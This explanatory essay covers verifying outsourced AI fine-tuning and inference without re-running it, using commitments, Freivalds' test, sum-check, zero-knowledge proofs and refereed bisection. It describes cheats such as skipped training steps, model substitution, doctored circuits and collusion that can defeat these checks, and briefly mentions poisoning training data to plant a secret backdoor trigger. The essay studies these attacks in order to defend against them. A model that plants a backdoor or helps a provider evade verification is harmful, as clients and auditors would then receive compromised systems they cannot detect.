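# Verifying expensive AI computation without re-running it, and how collusion between prover and verifier defeats the check

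## The problem of checking a computation too expensive to repeat

Verifiable computation is the study of how one party can check another party's result without repeating the computation. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Art Report*, describe the problem with two agents, a verifier and a prover. The verifier sends the prover a description of a computation. The prover returns an output and some evidence, which the verifier uses to decide whether the output came from the computation it requested. The check must take much less work than the computation itself. It covers only execution, so a faithful run of a bad program passes.

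Theorists worked on this problem long before anyone rented out AI hardware. *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them*, a review of the field, opens with a 1991 line from Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy about one reliable PC monitoring a herd of supercomputers. Cloud companies now own most such machines. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of $550,000 to $1 million for the hardware needed to run Kimi K3, a large language model with public weights, so most people who want its answers buy them from someone who owns such hardware. Clients buy fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to their data, in the same way.

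The client wants the result and pays for it. The prover, also called the solver, proposer, trainer or provider, runs the computation and claims a result. The verifier checks the claim, and may be the client or someone the client appoints.

Suppose a client pays 100,000 dollars for a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps, where each step updates the model's weights from one batch of data. An honest run costs the prover 8 dollars a step, or 80,000 dollars, and leaves a profit of 20,000. A prover who skips three quarters of the steps spends only 20,000 and makes a profit of 80,000. The client could hire a second company to repeat the run, but that would nearly double the price of the job, and the client would have the same reason to doubt the second company.

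*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of cheating under-training. In its example, a client pays for three passes over 100,000 samples but gets a model trained for one pass over 50,000, a sixth of the work. The prover may also start from a weaker base model than the contract specifies. Or an employee may add poisoned examples to the training set that make the model misbehave on a secret trigger, then delete them after training.

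A prover that serves answers can save money by substituting a cheaper model for the one it bills for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a provider that bills for Llama-3.1-405B but runs the much smaller Llama-3.1-70B, or a copy of the 405B model with its weights rounded to fewer bits. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats substitution on a small fraction of requests as the hard case, because it still saves money and most of the answers are genuine. There is some evidence that providers substitute models in practice. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three "shadow APIs", services that claim to pass on access to official models, and found signs at some endpoints consistent with false claims about the model. These services are grey-market sellers, and the audit does not show how often established providers cheat.

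The client can learn little about a computation by inspecting its result. *Sable* (2026) observes that a user of a hosted model receives only text. For training, *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that a delivered model and a plausible loss curve (the record of the model's error during training) do not establish that the prover followed the agreed procedure. A model trained for 2,500 steps may do well enough on a rough test. Tests on outputs must also avoid flagging honest providers, who may run the same model in different ways. *API-TAIL* accepts a false-alarm rate of up to 10 percent for each honest endpoint.

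### Fixing the record before the questions

The alternative is to examine how the prover reached the result. A trace is the sequence of intermediate states or values that a computation passes through. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) defines the trace of a neural network's answer as the list of activations, the numbers that the network's units output. For fine-tuning, the trace is the state after each step. Besides the weights, Xia and colleagues include in that state the optimiser's running averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the place in the dataset. If a saved state lacks one of these, a re-run from it can diverge even though the weights look right.

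A complete and valid trace would prove that the computation was done correctly, but reading all of it takes the verifier as much work as the original computation. The verifier therefore checks only a few places. This helps only if the prover cannot rewrite the trace after learning which places will be checked, so the prover first sends a commitment, a short digest that fixes the data. The digest is usually the output of a hash function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. When the prover later reveals the data, the verifier hashes them and compares the result with the digest.

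With one hash over the whole trace, the verifier would have to read the whole trace to check any part of it. A Merkle tree lets the verifier check a single state without reading the rest. The prover hashes each of the 10,000 states, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. To open one state, the prover sends that state and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, and the verifier recomputes the root from them. This takes 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes of extra data. Any change to any state would change the root. However, as Xia and colleagues note, a valid hash does not certify that the prover executed anything. A prover can commit to 10,000 invented states as easily as to real ones.

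The challenge is the verifier's random choice of which steps to inspect. The prover must not know the challenge before committing, since a prover that did could prepare a trace that is correct only at those steps. The reference protocol of Xia and colleagues enforces this order with a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers at regular intervals. The verifier acknowledges the sealed record, takes the first beacon value published after that, and uses it to derive the list of steps to inspect. Their working prototype draws its randomness locally instead. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme in which a committee audits outsourced training, also requires the provider to commit before anyone reveals the randomness.

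### Completeness, and soundness against whom

A check has completeness if the verifier accepts a correct result from an honest prover. It has soundness if the verifier rejects a false result, except with a stated probability called the soundness error. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) defines soundness as holding for every strategy a cheating prover might follow.

Thaler's definition allows a soundness error of up to 1/3. The threshold is only a convention, because the verifier can shrink the error by repeating the check. If an honest prover always passes, the verifier can run the check 20 times with fresh challenges and reject on any failure, which brings an error of 1/3 below one in three billion. Cryptographic applications need a far smaller error, such as 2^-128.

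The strength of a soundness claim depends on which provers it covers. Statistical soundness holds against any prover, whatever its computing power, and Thaler mainly reserves the word "proof" for protocols that have it. A protocol with computational soundness is an "argument", and it is sound only against provers with limited computing power (formally, those whose running time is at most polynomial in the input size). Convincing evidence for a false result may exist in an argument, but finding it would take more computation than any real prover has. Checks that rely on a Merkle tree are arguments, because a prover with unlimited computing power could find two different traces with the same root.

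A more modest goal is to make cheating unprofitable. Anchuri and colleagues defend their sampling test on these grounds, arguing that a rational provider facing severe penalties will not accept even a small risk of detection on each query. In the fine-tuning example, suppose that a prover who is caught loses only the fee. It then risks 100,000 dollars to save 60,000, so skipping steps becomes unprofitable once the chance of detection exceeds 60 percent. A cryptographer would call a soundness error of nearly 40 percent useless, but it could be enough to deter a company that only wants money. It would not deter the employee with the backdoor, who has no interest in the 60,000 dollars.

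Anchuri and colleagues also limit the kind of cheating they promise to catch. Their term "other-model soundness" covers a server that runs a different model whose behaviour differs substantially from the correct model's. For a server that fabricates its answer and trace by any means, they report attacks that failed in experiments and leave a full guarantee for language models as an open problem.

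### Freivalds' test

Checking a result can take less computation than producing it, though this is not obvious. The standard demonstration, which Freivalds published in 1977, concerns the product of two matrices. It is directly relevant to AI because most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication.

Suppose a prover claims that C is the product of two n by n matrices, A and B. The verifier checks this claim without computing AB. It picks a vector r of n random numbers, computes Br, and multiplies the result by A to get A(Br). It then computes Cr and accepts if A(Br) and Cr are equal.

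In a small example, all arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 matters, and each matrix is written as a list of its rows. The true product of A = [[1,2],[3,4]] and B = [[5,6],[7,8]] is [[19,22],[43,50]], but the prover claims C = [[19,23],[43,50]], with one entry off by one. If the verifier draws r = (3,7), then Br = (57,77) and A(Br) = (211,479), which reduces to (9,75). The claimed matrix gives Cr = (218,479), which reduces to (16,75). The first entries differ, so the verifier rejects the claim. For any draw r = (r1,r2), Cr and A(Br) differ by (r2,0), so the false claim passes only if r2 is 0, which has probability 1/101. A second independent draw reduces that probability to 1/10,201.

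The bound does not depend on this particular error. If C is not AB, then the matrix C - AB has a nonzero entry in some column j. If every entry of r except the j-th is fixed, exactly one of the 101 possible values of the j-th entry makes the row containing the error multiply out to zero. With a prime p in place of 101, the soundness error is at most 1/p, and a prime near 2^31 brings it to about one in two billion. This bound holds however much computing power the prover has, so the soundness is statistical. Thaler presents a variant that uses successive powers of a single random number as the vector. It needs less randomness, but the error can reach (n-1)/p, so large matrices need a larger prime.

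For 2 by 2 matrices, the test takes 12 multiplications, more than the 8 needed to compute the product directly, but it saves work on much larger matrices. For two 10,000 by 10,000 matrices, the schoolbook method takes 10^12 multiplications. The test multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, at 10^8 multiplications each, for a total of 3 x 10^8, which is more than 3,000 times fewer. The fastest known method of multiplying matrices needs a number of operations that grows roughly as n^2.37, which is still faster growth than the test's n^2, and Thaler describes that method as impractical.

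The test requires the prover to fix C before the verifier draws r, and the soundness proof for the version in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) depends on that order. The verifier also needs the matrices themselves. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that an auditor therefore cannot run the test if the provider keeps its weights secret and publishes only a commitment to them.

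The test saves nothing when B is a single vector, because it then takes as much computation as the product. A language model that writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time mostly multiplies matrices by vectors, so it runs into this problem. Merbaum and colleagues address it with a challenge vector that is nearly all zeros and therefore quick to multiply. On its own, such a vector would usually miss an error in a single entry, so they apply an error-correcting code that spreads any error over many entries. Anyone can prepare the encoded copy of the matrix in advance and check it. For a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, the client's share of the work took 7.27 milliseconds, including hiding its input from the server, against 135.12 milliseconds for doing the multiplication itself.

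### Checking a whole run

Freivalds' test checks a single matrix multiplication. A fine-tuning run chains together many multiplications, with other operations in between, so a verifier that tested each product separately would have to receive every intermediate matrix and perform the other operations itself.

There are three ways to check a whole computation. In a proof, a single prover supplies evidence about the entire run, using tools such as the sum-check protocol and succinct proofs. The verifier need not trust the prover, but anyone who relies on the verdict must trust that the verifier drew its challenges at random and did not leak them. In a dispute, several provers run the same job, and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement by running one small step. This gives the right answer as long as at least one prover is honest. In a sample, the verifier re-runs a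 few randomly chosen pieces of a committed trace. This assumes that the verifier actually does the work and keeps its choice secret until the prover has committed, and that errors are common enough for a few draws to hit one. A few draws are likely to catch 7,500 skipped steps but likely to miss a single poisoned batch among 10,000.

A client can add payments and penalties to any of these, but paid verifiers face the verifier's dilemma. When cheating is rare, checking costs them more than they can expect to earn from it, so they stop checking.

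All of these methods assume somebody's honesty or independence, often in their definitions. Woodcock and colleagues define an interactive proof as an exchange between a possibly untrustworthy prover and an honest verifier. Thaler explains that the model for proofs with several provers assumes the provers do not tell each other about the challenges they receive. Running a job on several clouds and comparing the answers assumes that the clouds' failures are unrelated. *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* doubts this because cloud platforms tend to use the same hardware and software. Xia and colleagues exclude collusion between provider and auditor from the scope of their system.

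Collusion here means cooperation between parties whose independence a protocol relies on, whether by agreement or through common ownership. A client that checks the computation itself has no reason to collude with the prover. Collusion becomes a risk when the client hires a verifier, or when an outsider such as a regulator relies on that verifier's word. In the fine-tuning example, the prover saves $60,000 by skipping steps and can use any part of that sum to bribe the verifier.

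## Getting a proof from a single prover

Many proofs of AI computation descend from the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1990. It lets a prover convince a verifier of the value of a very long sum without the verifier adding up the terms. Much of the later work consists of rewriting other computations as sums.

### The sum-check protocol

Take the function g(x,y) = 2x + xy + 3, with all arithmetic modulo 101 as before. The prover claims that the values of g add up to 17 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values are 3, 3, 5 and 6, so the claim is true and anyone can check it directly. With 30 variables instead of two, the sum would have about a billion terms.

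The protocol removes one variable in each round. In the first round, the prover keeps x as a variable, sums g over y, and sends the resulting polynomial, g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 5X + 6. Its values at 0 and 1 are 6 and 11, and the verifier checks that they add up to 17. This check proves little by itself, because a cheating prover could send any polynomial that passes it. The verifier therefore draws a random challenge, say 7, and computes 5 × 7 + 6 = 41. The prover must now show that g(7,0) + g(7,1) = 41, a sum with half as many terms.

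In the second round, the prover sends g(7,Y) = 17 + 7Y. The verifier checks that 17 + 24 = 41, draws the challenge 9, and computes 17 + 63 = 80. No variables remain, so the verifier evaluates g once itself, finds g(7,9) = 14 + 63 + 3 = 80, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover falsely claims that the sum is 18. Its first message must be a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 18, such as 6X + 6. At the challenge 7, this polynomial gives 48, while the true one gives 41, so the prover now has to defend another false claim. It can send 17 + 14Y, which passes the next check because 17 + 31 = 48. At the challenge 9, this second polynomial gives 143, which is 42 modulo 101. The verifier rejects because g(7,9) is 80.

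The prover escapes only if some challenge is a point where its false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, so the chance of escape in each round is at most d divided by the size of the field, the set of numbers used for the arithmetic. In the example, the bound is 1/101 per round and 2/101 overall. Real systems use much larger fields. A sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and with polynomials of degree 3 and a field of 2^128 elements, the total chance of escape stays below 2^-121. The soundness is statistical, as with Freivalds' test.

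### From one sum to a whole circuit

In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed how to check a whole computation by chaining such sums. Their protocol works on a layered arithmetic circuit, in which every gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. The inputs are at the bottom and the outputs at the top.

The protocol first turns each layer into a polynomial. It numbers the gates in binary, so a layer of 1,024 gates needs 10 bits, and treats each bit as a variable. Exactly one polynomial has degree at most one in every variable and equals each gate's value at that gate's string of bits. The function g above is this polynomial for a layer of four gates with values 3, 3, 5 and 6. The polynomial also has values at points that correspond to no gate, such as (7,9), and the verifier asks for its values there.

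Write V for the polynomial of one layer and U for that of the layer below. The two are linked by an equation that has the form of a sum over all pairs of gates b and c in the lower layer:

V(z) = Σ [ add(z,b,c) · (U(b) + U(c)) + mult(z,b,c) · U(b) · U(c) ]

Here add(z,b,c) is 1 if gate z adds the outputs of gates b and c, and 0 otherwise. The function mult is defined the same way for multiplication. These two functions describe the wiring, which the verifier knows.

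The prover first sends the output. The verifier picks a random point z and evaluates the output polynomial there, which gives a claim about V(z). The two parties run sum-check on the equation, and at the end the verifier needs the value of U at two random points. It does not know the lower layer, so the prover supplies both values, and a short extra exchange merges them into a claim about U at a single random point. The same procedure reduces this to a claim about the next layer down. At the bottom, the verifier evaluates the input polynomial and compares the result with the last claim.

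For a circuit of 100 layers with about a million gates each, sum-check takes 40 rounds per layer. The verifier checks about 4,000 short messages and makes one pass over the input, instead of evaluating 100 million gates. This saving depends on wiring regular enough for the verifier to evaluate add and mult quickly. Neural networks generally have such wiring because they repeat the same block many times.

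Sum-check applies directly to matrix multiplication, without the gate-by-gate treatment, because each entry of the product is already a sum over the shared index of the two matrices. Thaler shows that the prover can multiply two n × n matrices by any method and then needs only on the order of n^2 further operations for the proof. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, the protocol takes 14 rounds.

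*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) achieves a similar reduction with a different method. It weights the entries of the product with successive powers of a random number, which reduces the whole multiplication to one equation. Multiplying an *a* × *n* matrix by an *n* × *b* matrix then needs on the order of *an* + *nb* constraints (the equations that a proof must satisfy) instead of *abn*. For two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, that is about two million constraints instead of a billion. If a matrix is too large for one proof, the prover splits it into segments, proves each segment, and merges the proofs in pairs until one remains.

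### Committing to data the verifier cannot read

At the bottom of the circuit, the verifier has to evaluate the input polynomial, and for a language model the input includes the weights. The verifier may not be able to store billions of weights, and the prover may not want to reveal them. A polynomial commitment solves both problems. The prover commits to the polynomial in advance and later proves its value at any point the verifier chooses.

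One construction uses only the Merkle trees and error-correcting codes from the previous section. Suppose the polynomial has 10 billion coefficients. The prover arranges them in a table of 100,000 rows and 100,000 columns and lengthens each row with the code. It then builds a Merkle tree over the columns of the lengthened table and uses the root as the commitment.

To evaluate the polynomial at a point, the verifier uses that point to compute one weight for each row and one for each column. The polynomial's value is the sum of all coefficients, each multiplied by its row's weight and its column's weight. The prover multiplies each row by its weight, adds the rows together, and sends the resulting row of 100,000 numbers. The verifier then multiplies each number by its column's weight and adds up the results.

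To check that row, the verifier lengthens it with the same code, opens a few randomly chosen columns in the Merkle tree, and computes the weighted sum of each column using the row weights. Because the code is linear, each sum must equal the matching entry of the lengthened row. If the committed rows are valid codewords and any two codewords differ in at least half of their positions, each opened column has at least a one-half chance of revealing a false row, so 100 columns reduce the chance of missing it to at most 2^-100. A similar test with random weights checks that the committed rows are close to valid codewords. The opened columns would still contain 10 million numbers, so practical systems compress further.

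Some other polynomial commitments produce much smaller proofs but require someone to generate secret values and then destroy them. Anyone who keeps those values can forge proofs. With either kind of commitment, the result is an argument.

### Replacing the verifier's challenges with a hash

In the protocol so far, the verifier has to stay online and answer every message with a fresh challenge. In 1986, Fiat and Shamir described how the prover can instead compute each challenge itself, as a hash of everything it has sent so far. It cannot compute the hash before fixing the message, so the challenge still comes after the commitment. The exchange becomes one file that anyone can check at any time.

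Such a file is a SNARK, a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. Lean's *ArkLib* describes these proofs as typically far smaller than the computation they concern, and says checking them takes much less computation than a re-run. A zkSNARK is also zero-knowledge, so the verifier learns only that the statement is true. In Wang's scheme, for example, a provider publishes a commitment to its weights and attaches a proof to each answer, and the user checks the proof without learning the weights.

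The transform gives a cheating prover unlimited attempts, because the prover can discard any message that hashes to an unhelpful challenge and try another. In the example modulo 101, a prover who claims 18 would find a lucky first challenge after about 100 tries. An error of one in two billion is small enough when a live verifier allows only one attempt, but a modern GPU can compute billions of hashes per second. Non-interactive proofs therefore need errors closer to 2^-100.

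The hash must cover the statement as well as the messages. Suppose it leaves out the function g, and the false messages 6X + 6 and 17 + 14Y happen to hash to the challenges 7 and 9. The last check then requires g(7,9) to be 42. A prover who can still choose g can use 2x + xy + 66, which gives 143, or 42 modulo 101. The verifier accepts that this function adds up to 18, although its true sum is 67. Programmers have made this mistake in real proof systems.

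In 2025 Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Soukhanov found a problem that careful programming does not fix. Security proofs for the transform usually treat the hash as a perfectly random function, but a real hash is known code that a circuit can compute. The researchers attacked a standard argument built from the Goldwasser-Kalai-Rothblum protocol and a polynomial commitment. Their circuit computes the first challenge that the verifier will derive. It then produces an output that differs from the claimed one, but the polynomials for the two outputs agree at that challenge. The verifier checks only that point, so it does not detect the difference, and the prover can carry out the rest of the proof honestly.

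They also showed that for any circuit and any desired output, an attacker can build a second circuit that computes the same function, along with a proof of that output that passes verification even if the output is wrong. So a client can't trust a proof just because the circuit computes the right function.

The attack mainly requires that the circuit be deep enough to compute the hash and that the verifier accept a circuit the prover has doctored. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the result exciting in theory but unlikely to break real systems, because the situations it needs are still highly contrived. That seems right for AI inference as long as the client, or someone it trusts, generates the circuit from a published architecture. It is less reassuring if the provider supplies the circuit. Searching the circuit for hash functions would not show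 whether it had been doctored, because some systems include them for good reasons. Wang's circuits, for instance, hash the weights to tie them to the commitment.

One repair is to choose a hash too deep for the circuit to compute. In 2025, Arnon and Yogev proposed adding a specially designed proof of work to the transform, and they proved in an idealised model that this resists this family of attacks. A client that can stay online can also go back to drawing the challenges itself, but then the transcript won't convince anyone else, because the client and prover could have written it together.

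### Why neural networks are costly to prove

If a matrix product adds so little to the prover's work, most of the extra work must come from elsewhere. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLLM*, point to the non-linear functions in language models and to representing real numbers in a finite field. Both add computation and memory use, and both can reduce precision.

GPUs compute with floating-point numbers, which round after nearly every operation. A field has no rounding and no fractions in the ordinary sense. The usual workaround is fixed-point conversion, in which the prover multiplies every number by a power of two and rounds to the nearest integer. With a factor of 256, the weight 0.3172 becomes 81, which stands for 0.3164. Multiplying two such integers gives a result scaled by 256 twice, so the prover must divide by 256 and prove that it rounded correctly. In *Spain*, DeStefano,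 Golub and colleagues write that the need to translate a computation into equations has so far blocked systematic support for numerical work.

Non-linear functions are harder, because a circuit can only add and multiply. For example, root-mean-square normalisation, which divides a list of numbers by their typical size, requires a square root. In Wang's treatment, the prover supplies the root r instead of computing it inside the circuit. To prove that r fits a list of n numbers, the prover writes the sum of their squares as Qn + R, with R smaller than n, and shows that r^2 ≤ Q + 1 < (r + 1)^2.

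For the list 3, 4, 5, 6, the squares add up to 86, so Q is 21, R is 2 and r is 4. The true value is 4.64, so plain integers are too coarse. If the prover first multiplies the list by 100, r is 463, which represents 4.63. Each inequality also adds work because the elements of a field have no order, so the prover has to show that certain numbers fall within a fixed range, for example by breaking them into bits.

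Exponentials are even harder to prove, and language models need them for softmax, the function that turns scores into proportions. Provers often handle these with a lookup argument. The prover and verifier agree on a table of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used appears in the table. The table has 256 rows for 8-bit inputs but would have more than four billion for 32-bit inputs, so proofs take less computation when the model uses lower-precision numbers.

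The largest recent efficiency gains come from proving a language model's whole output at once. A model writes one token at a time, and early systems proved each token separately. Once the answer exists, the prover can instead feed the whole transcript through the model in one pass and prove that each token follows from those before it. This works because a token's computation depends only on earlier tokens. The single pass also replaces many matrix-vector products with a few matrix-matrix products, which are more efficient to prove. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) calls this one-shot transcript proving. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) likewise certifies the finished output sequence without encoding how it was generated.

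### Measured costs

General-purpose provers, which handle arbitrary programs, remain extremely slow. Ron Rothblum cites an estimate by Thaler that proving a computation takes 10,000 to a million times as much work as running it. The low end matches an early 2025 estimate of the overhead for AI.

Specialised systems had already begun to improve on this. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, produced a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes on a GPU. They said the proof covered the entire inference, but Gailly and colleagues class zkLLM among systems that handle only particular components, such as softmax. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved an inference of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in under 25 seconds, 279 and 185 times faster than two systems from 2024. Gailly and colleagues call zkGPT a partial implementation for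 a single token.

In 2026 *zkAgent* cut the proving time for GPT-2 to 0.40 seconds per token on a transcript of 512 tokens. Wang, Lou and colleagues report that this is 767 times faster than zkGPT, which implies more than 300 seconds per token for zkGPT, far above the 25 seconds reported in the zkGPT paper. The longer transcript may explain part of the gap, but relative to 25 seconds the speed-up would be closer to 60 times. Faster checking is just as important to a client, and the single proof took 0.42 seconds to check, compared with 4,361 seconds for 512 separate proofs. The system can also include the results of external tools in the proof, and a run of a coding assistant took about 100 seconds to prove.

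*DeepProve* reached 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a family of small models from Google. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to 1,855 tokens per minute.

These are all small models, and in February 2026 *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large ones. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports a more hopeful talk given in May by Bing-Jyue Chen. He described how his group and others had narrowed the gap over two years, so that real-time proofs for frontier models looked increasingly plausible within some years.

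In August an Israeli company, Attestable, announced that it had solved the problem. CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* repeats the company's claim of a mathematical breakthrough but gives no technical detail. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* discusses the company's technical post, which reports results for Gemma 4 31B, a 31-billion-parameter model, on one H100, a data-centre GPU. The prover handled 53 tokens per second on a single sequence of 16,000 tokens, and 77 on a batch of four shorter sequences. The company calls these alpha results and states that the prover accepts at most 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what the model can take, and converts the matrix multiplications to integer arithmetic.

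According to noze, the post does not name the proof system or give its parameters, a soundness analysis, the total proving time or the memory it needs. As of 12 August the company had released nothing that would let an outsider repeat the measurements. Outsiders therefore have to take the company's word for the claim of 100-bit security, although the product is meant to make such trust unnecessary.

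A system called FlashProve followed in November, and its code is public. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the system, which researchers at the company built with colleagues at several universities and firms. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The computation needed for proving scales with the smaller number. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100 with 24 processor cores. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and only has to be done once for roughly 16 million requests.

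| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Time to check a proof | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 2.5 | 0.42 s | transcript of 512 tokens | Wang and colleagues |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 2.9 | 1 to 3.7 s | not distributed | Gailly and colleagues |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 1.4 | 1 to 3.7 s | not distributed | Gailly and colleagues |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 to 77 | 0.16 to 0.65 s | one H100, alpha results | noze |
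| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 17 to 21 s | one H100, batched requests | Help Net Security |

The models, machines and sequence lengths differ, so the table supports only rough comparisons. If Gemma 4 31B uses all its parameters for every token, Attestable and FlashProve process a similar number of parameters per second on the same type of GPU. That makes Attestable's speed believable, but it doesn't show whether its proofs are sound.

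Measured directly, proving with FlashProve took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving of the same model on eight H100s, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. This overhead is less than a hundredth of the early 2025 estimate. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, a proof adds about $7.60 per million tokens to a serving cost of around 10 cents.

The speed depends on proving many requests together. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 111 tokens per second for a batch of 24 requests but only 17 for a single request, with each request limited to 1,024 tokens. At that length, proving a single request takes about a minute, and proving a batch of 24 takes nearly four. Each proof is 18.78 megabytes, while the answer it covers is a few kilobytes. The system could suit an auditor who asks for proofs of selected answers, but it would hardly suit a chat service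 that proves every answer. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy the system.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows that an answer came from the committed weights, but not that those weights belong to the model the provider advertises. A provider could commit to a 70-billion-parameter model, sell it as a 405-billion-parameter one, and still give a valid proof for every answer. If the weights are public, a client or auditor can compute the commitment from a downloaded copy and compare it with the provider's. If the weights are secret, users need someone to vouch that the commitment matches the advertised model. An evaluator could test the model behind a published commitment, and users could then confirm that their answers come from the tested model. They would still have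 to trust the evaluator, who might have reasons to side with the provider.

The proof also applies to the prover's integer version of the model. FlashProve's tests used weights rounded to 4 bits, and Attestable's prover uses 8-bit integers for matrix products. If the provider serves the ordinary floating-point model and proves the integer version afterwards, the two may choose different tokens. If it serves the integer version, the client gets a slightly different model from the one in the published benchmarks. Gailly and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy for *DeepProve*, but they tested two model families, and a cryptographic proof does not show that the result holds for others.

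Even a very small implementation error can also let a prover cheat. In Wang's normalisation, R must be less than n. If a programmer leaves out this condition, a cheating prover given the list 3, 4, 5, 6 can set Q to 0 and R to 86. The sum still comes to 86, and r = 1 satisfies the inequality, so the prover can divide by 1 where the model divides by 4. Every proof from an honest prover would still pass, so ordinary testing would not reveal the missing condition.

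The FlashProve team tried to rule out such gaps with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The team wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. A faster C++ verifier, which most clients would run, agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof, but this is weaker than a theorem about the C++ program. As Help Net Security notes, the team does not promise that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all match, and somebody still has to read the Lean statements to check that they express the right thing.

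### Proving a fine-tuning run

A proof of training would be more useful to the client in the running example than a proof of any single answer. It would cover all 10,000 steps, so the prover could not skip any. If the client had fixed the dataset with a commitment beforehand, the proof would also expose the employee who slipped in a poisoned batch.

Proving training would also take far more computation than proving inference. Each training step runs the model forwards, works backwards through it to find how every weight should change, and then updates the weights. This takes about three times as much arithmetic as the forward run that an inference proof covers. The proof must also show that each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

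Abbaszadeh, Pappas, Katz and Papadopoulos built such a system, Kaizen, in 2024. They tested it on an image classifier with 10 million parameters, trained on batches of 16 images. The proof was 1.63 megabytes and took 130 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps. Producing it took 15 minutes per step, so proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 104 days. Llama 4 Maverick uses more than a thousand times as many parameters to process each token.

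Suppose the overhead for proving training fell to the 72 times that FlashProve reached for inference. A step that costs 8 dollars to run would then cost 576 dollars to prove, and proving the whole run would cost 5.76 million dollars, for a job that sells for 100,000. An honest prover could pay for the proof out of its 20,000-dollar profit only if proving cost less than a quarter as much as the training.

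## Settling a dispute by finding the first step that differs

Hiring a second company to repeat the fine-tuning run would cost the client another 100,000 dollars, compared with 5.76 million for a proof. If the two results differ, the client needs to find out which one is wrong. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Guy Rothblum, 2011) showed how a client with little computing power can do this. The method, called refereed delegation, works as long as one of the provers is honest.

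If the provers return the same result, the client accepts it. If their results differ, the client can act as the referee, since refereeing takes little computation. Debate between AI models uses this structure, with a person as the referee.

### Bisection

Both provers start from the same base model, dataset and random seed, and a fixed rule determines each state of the run from the one before. If they finish with different models, they must at some step have gone from the same state to different ones. At least one of them got that step wrong, and the referee can tell which by running that step.

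The referee finds the step by binary search. It asks both provers for a hash of their state after step 5,000. If the hashes match, the disagreement arose in the second half of the run, and if they differ, it arose in the first half. The referee then asks about the middle of that half, and so on. Each round halves the range, so 14 rounds reduce 10,000 steps to one. By then each prover has sent 448 bytes of hashes.

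Suppose one prover trains honestly for 2,500 steps and then stops, claiming that the remaining 7,500 steps did not change the weights. The provers' hashes differ at step 5,000, match at step 2,500, and differ at step 3,750. After 14 rounds the referee has found that the provers first disagree at step 2,501. It runs that step from the state they agree on at step 2,500 and gets the honest prover's state.

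### Why the honest prover wins

Throughout the search, the provers agree on the state at the start of the range and disagree on the state at the end. This is true at first because they share a base model and have returned different results, and each round keeps it true, whatever hash the cheating prover sends. When only one step remains, the state before it is correct because it matches the honest prover's. Running the step therefore gives the honest prover's next state.

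The search finds an error, but not necessarily the earliest one. A prover that goes wrong at step 3,000 could still send the correct hash for step 5,000, perhaps by copying it from the honest prover, and the referee would then search only the second half. But the cheating prover's final result is still wrong, so it must go wrong again in that half, and the referee will find a step where it does.

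This procedure works only if a prover cannot change its earlier claims. To run step 2,501, the referee needs the full state after step 2,500, not just its hash. A cheating prover could supply a different state, chosen so that running step 2,501 on it produces the prover's false result. The referee prevents this by hashing the state it receives and comparing the result with the hash both provers gave earlier.

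*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes how a prover who finds two consecutive fake states with the same hashes as the real ones can mislead the referee, who sees a valid step and rules for the wrong side. The protocol's soundness is therefore computational, because it depends on such states being too hard to find. The paper suggests longer hashes for very long computations. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) includes a one-round protocol with statistical soundness, but it covers a narrower class of computations, roughly those that split well into parallel parts.

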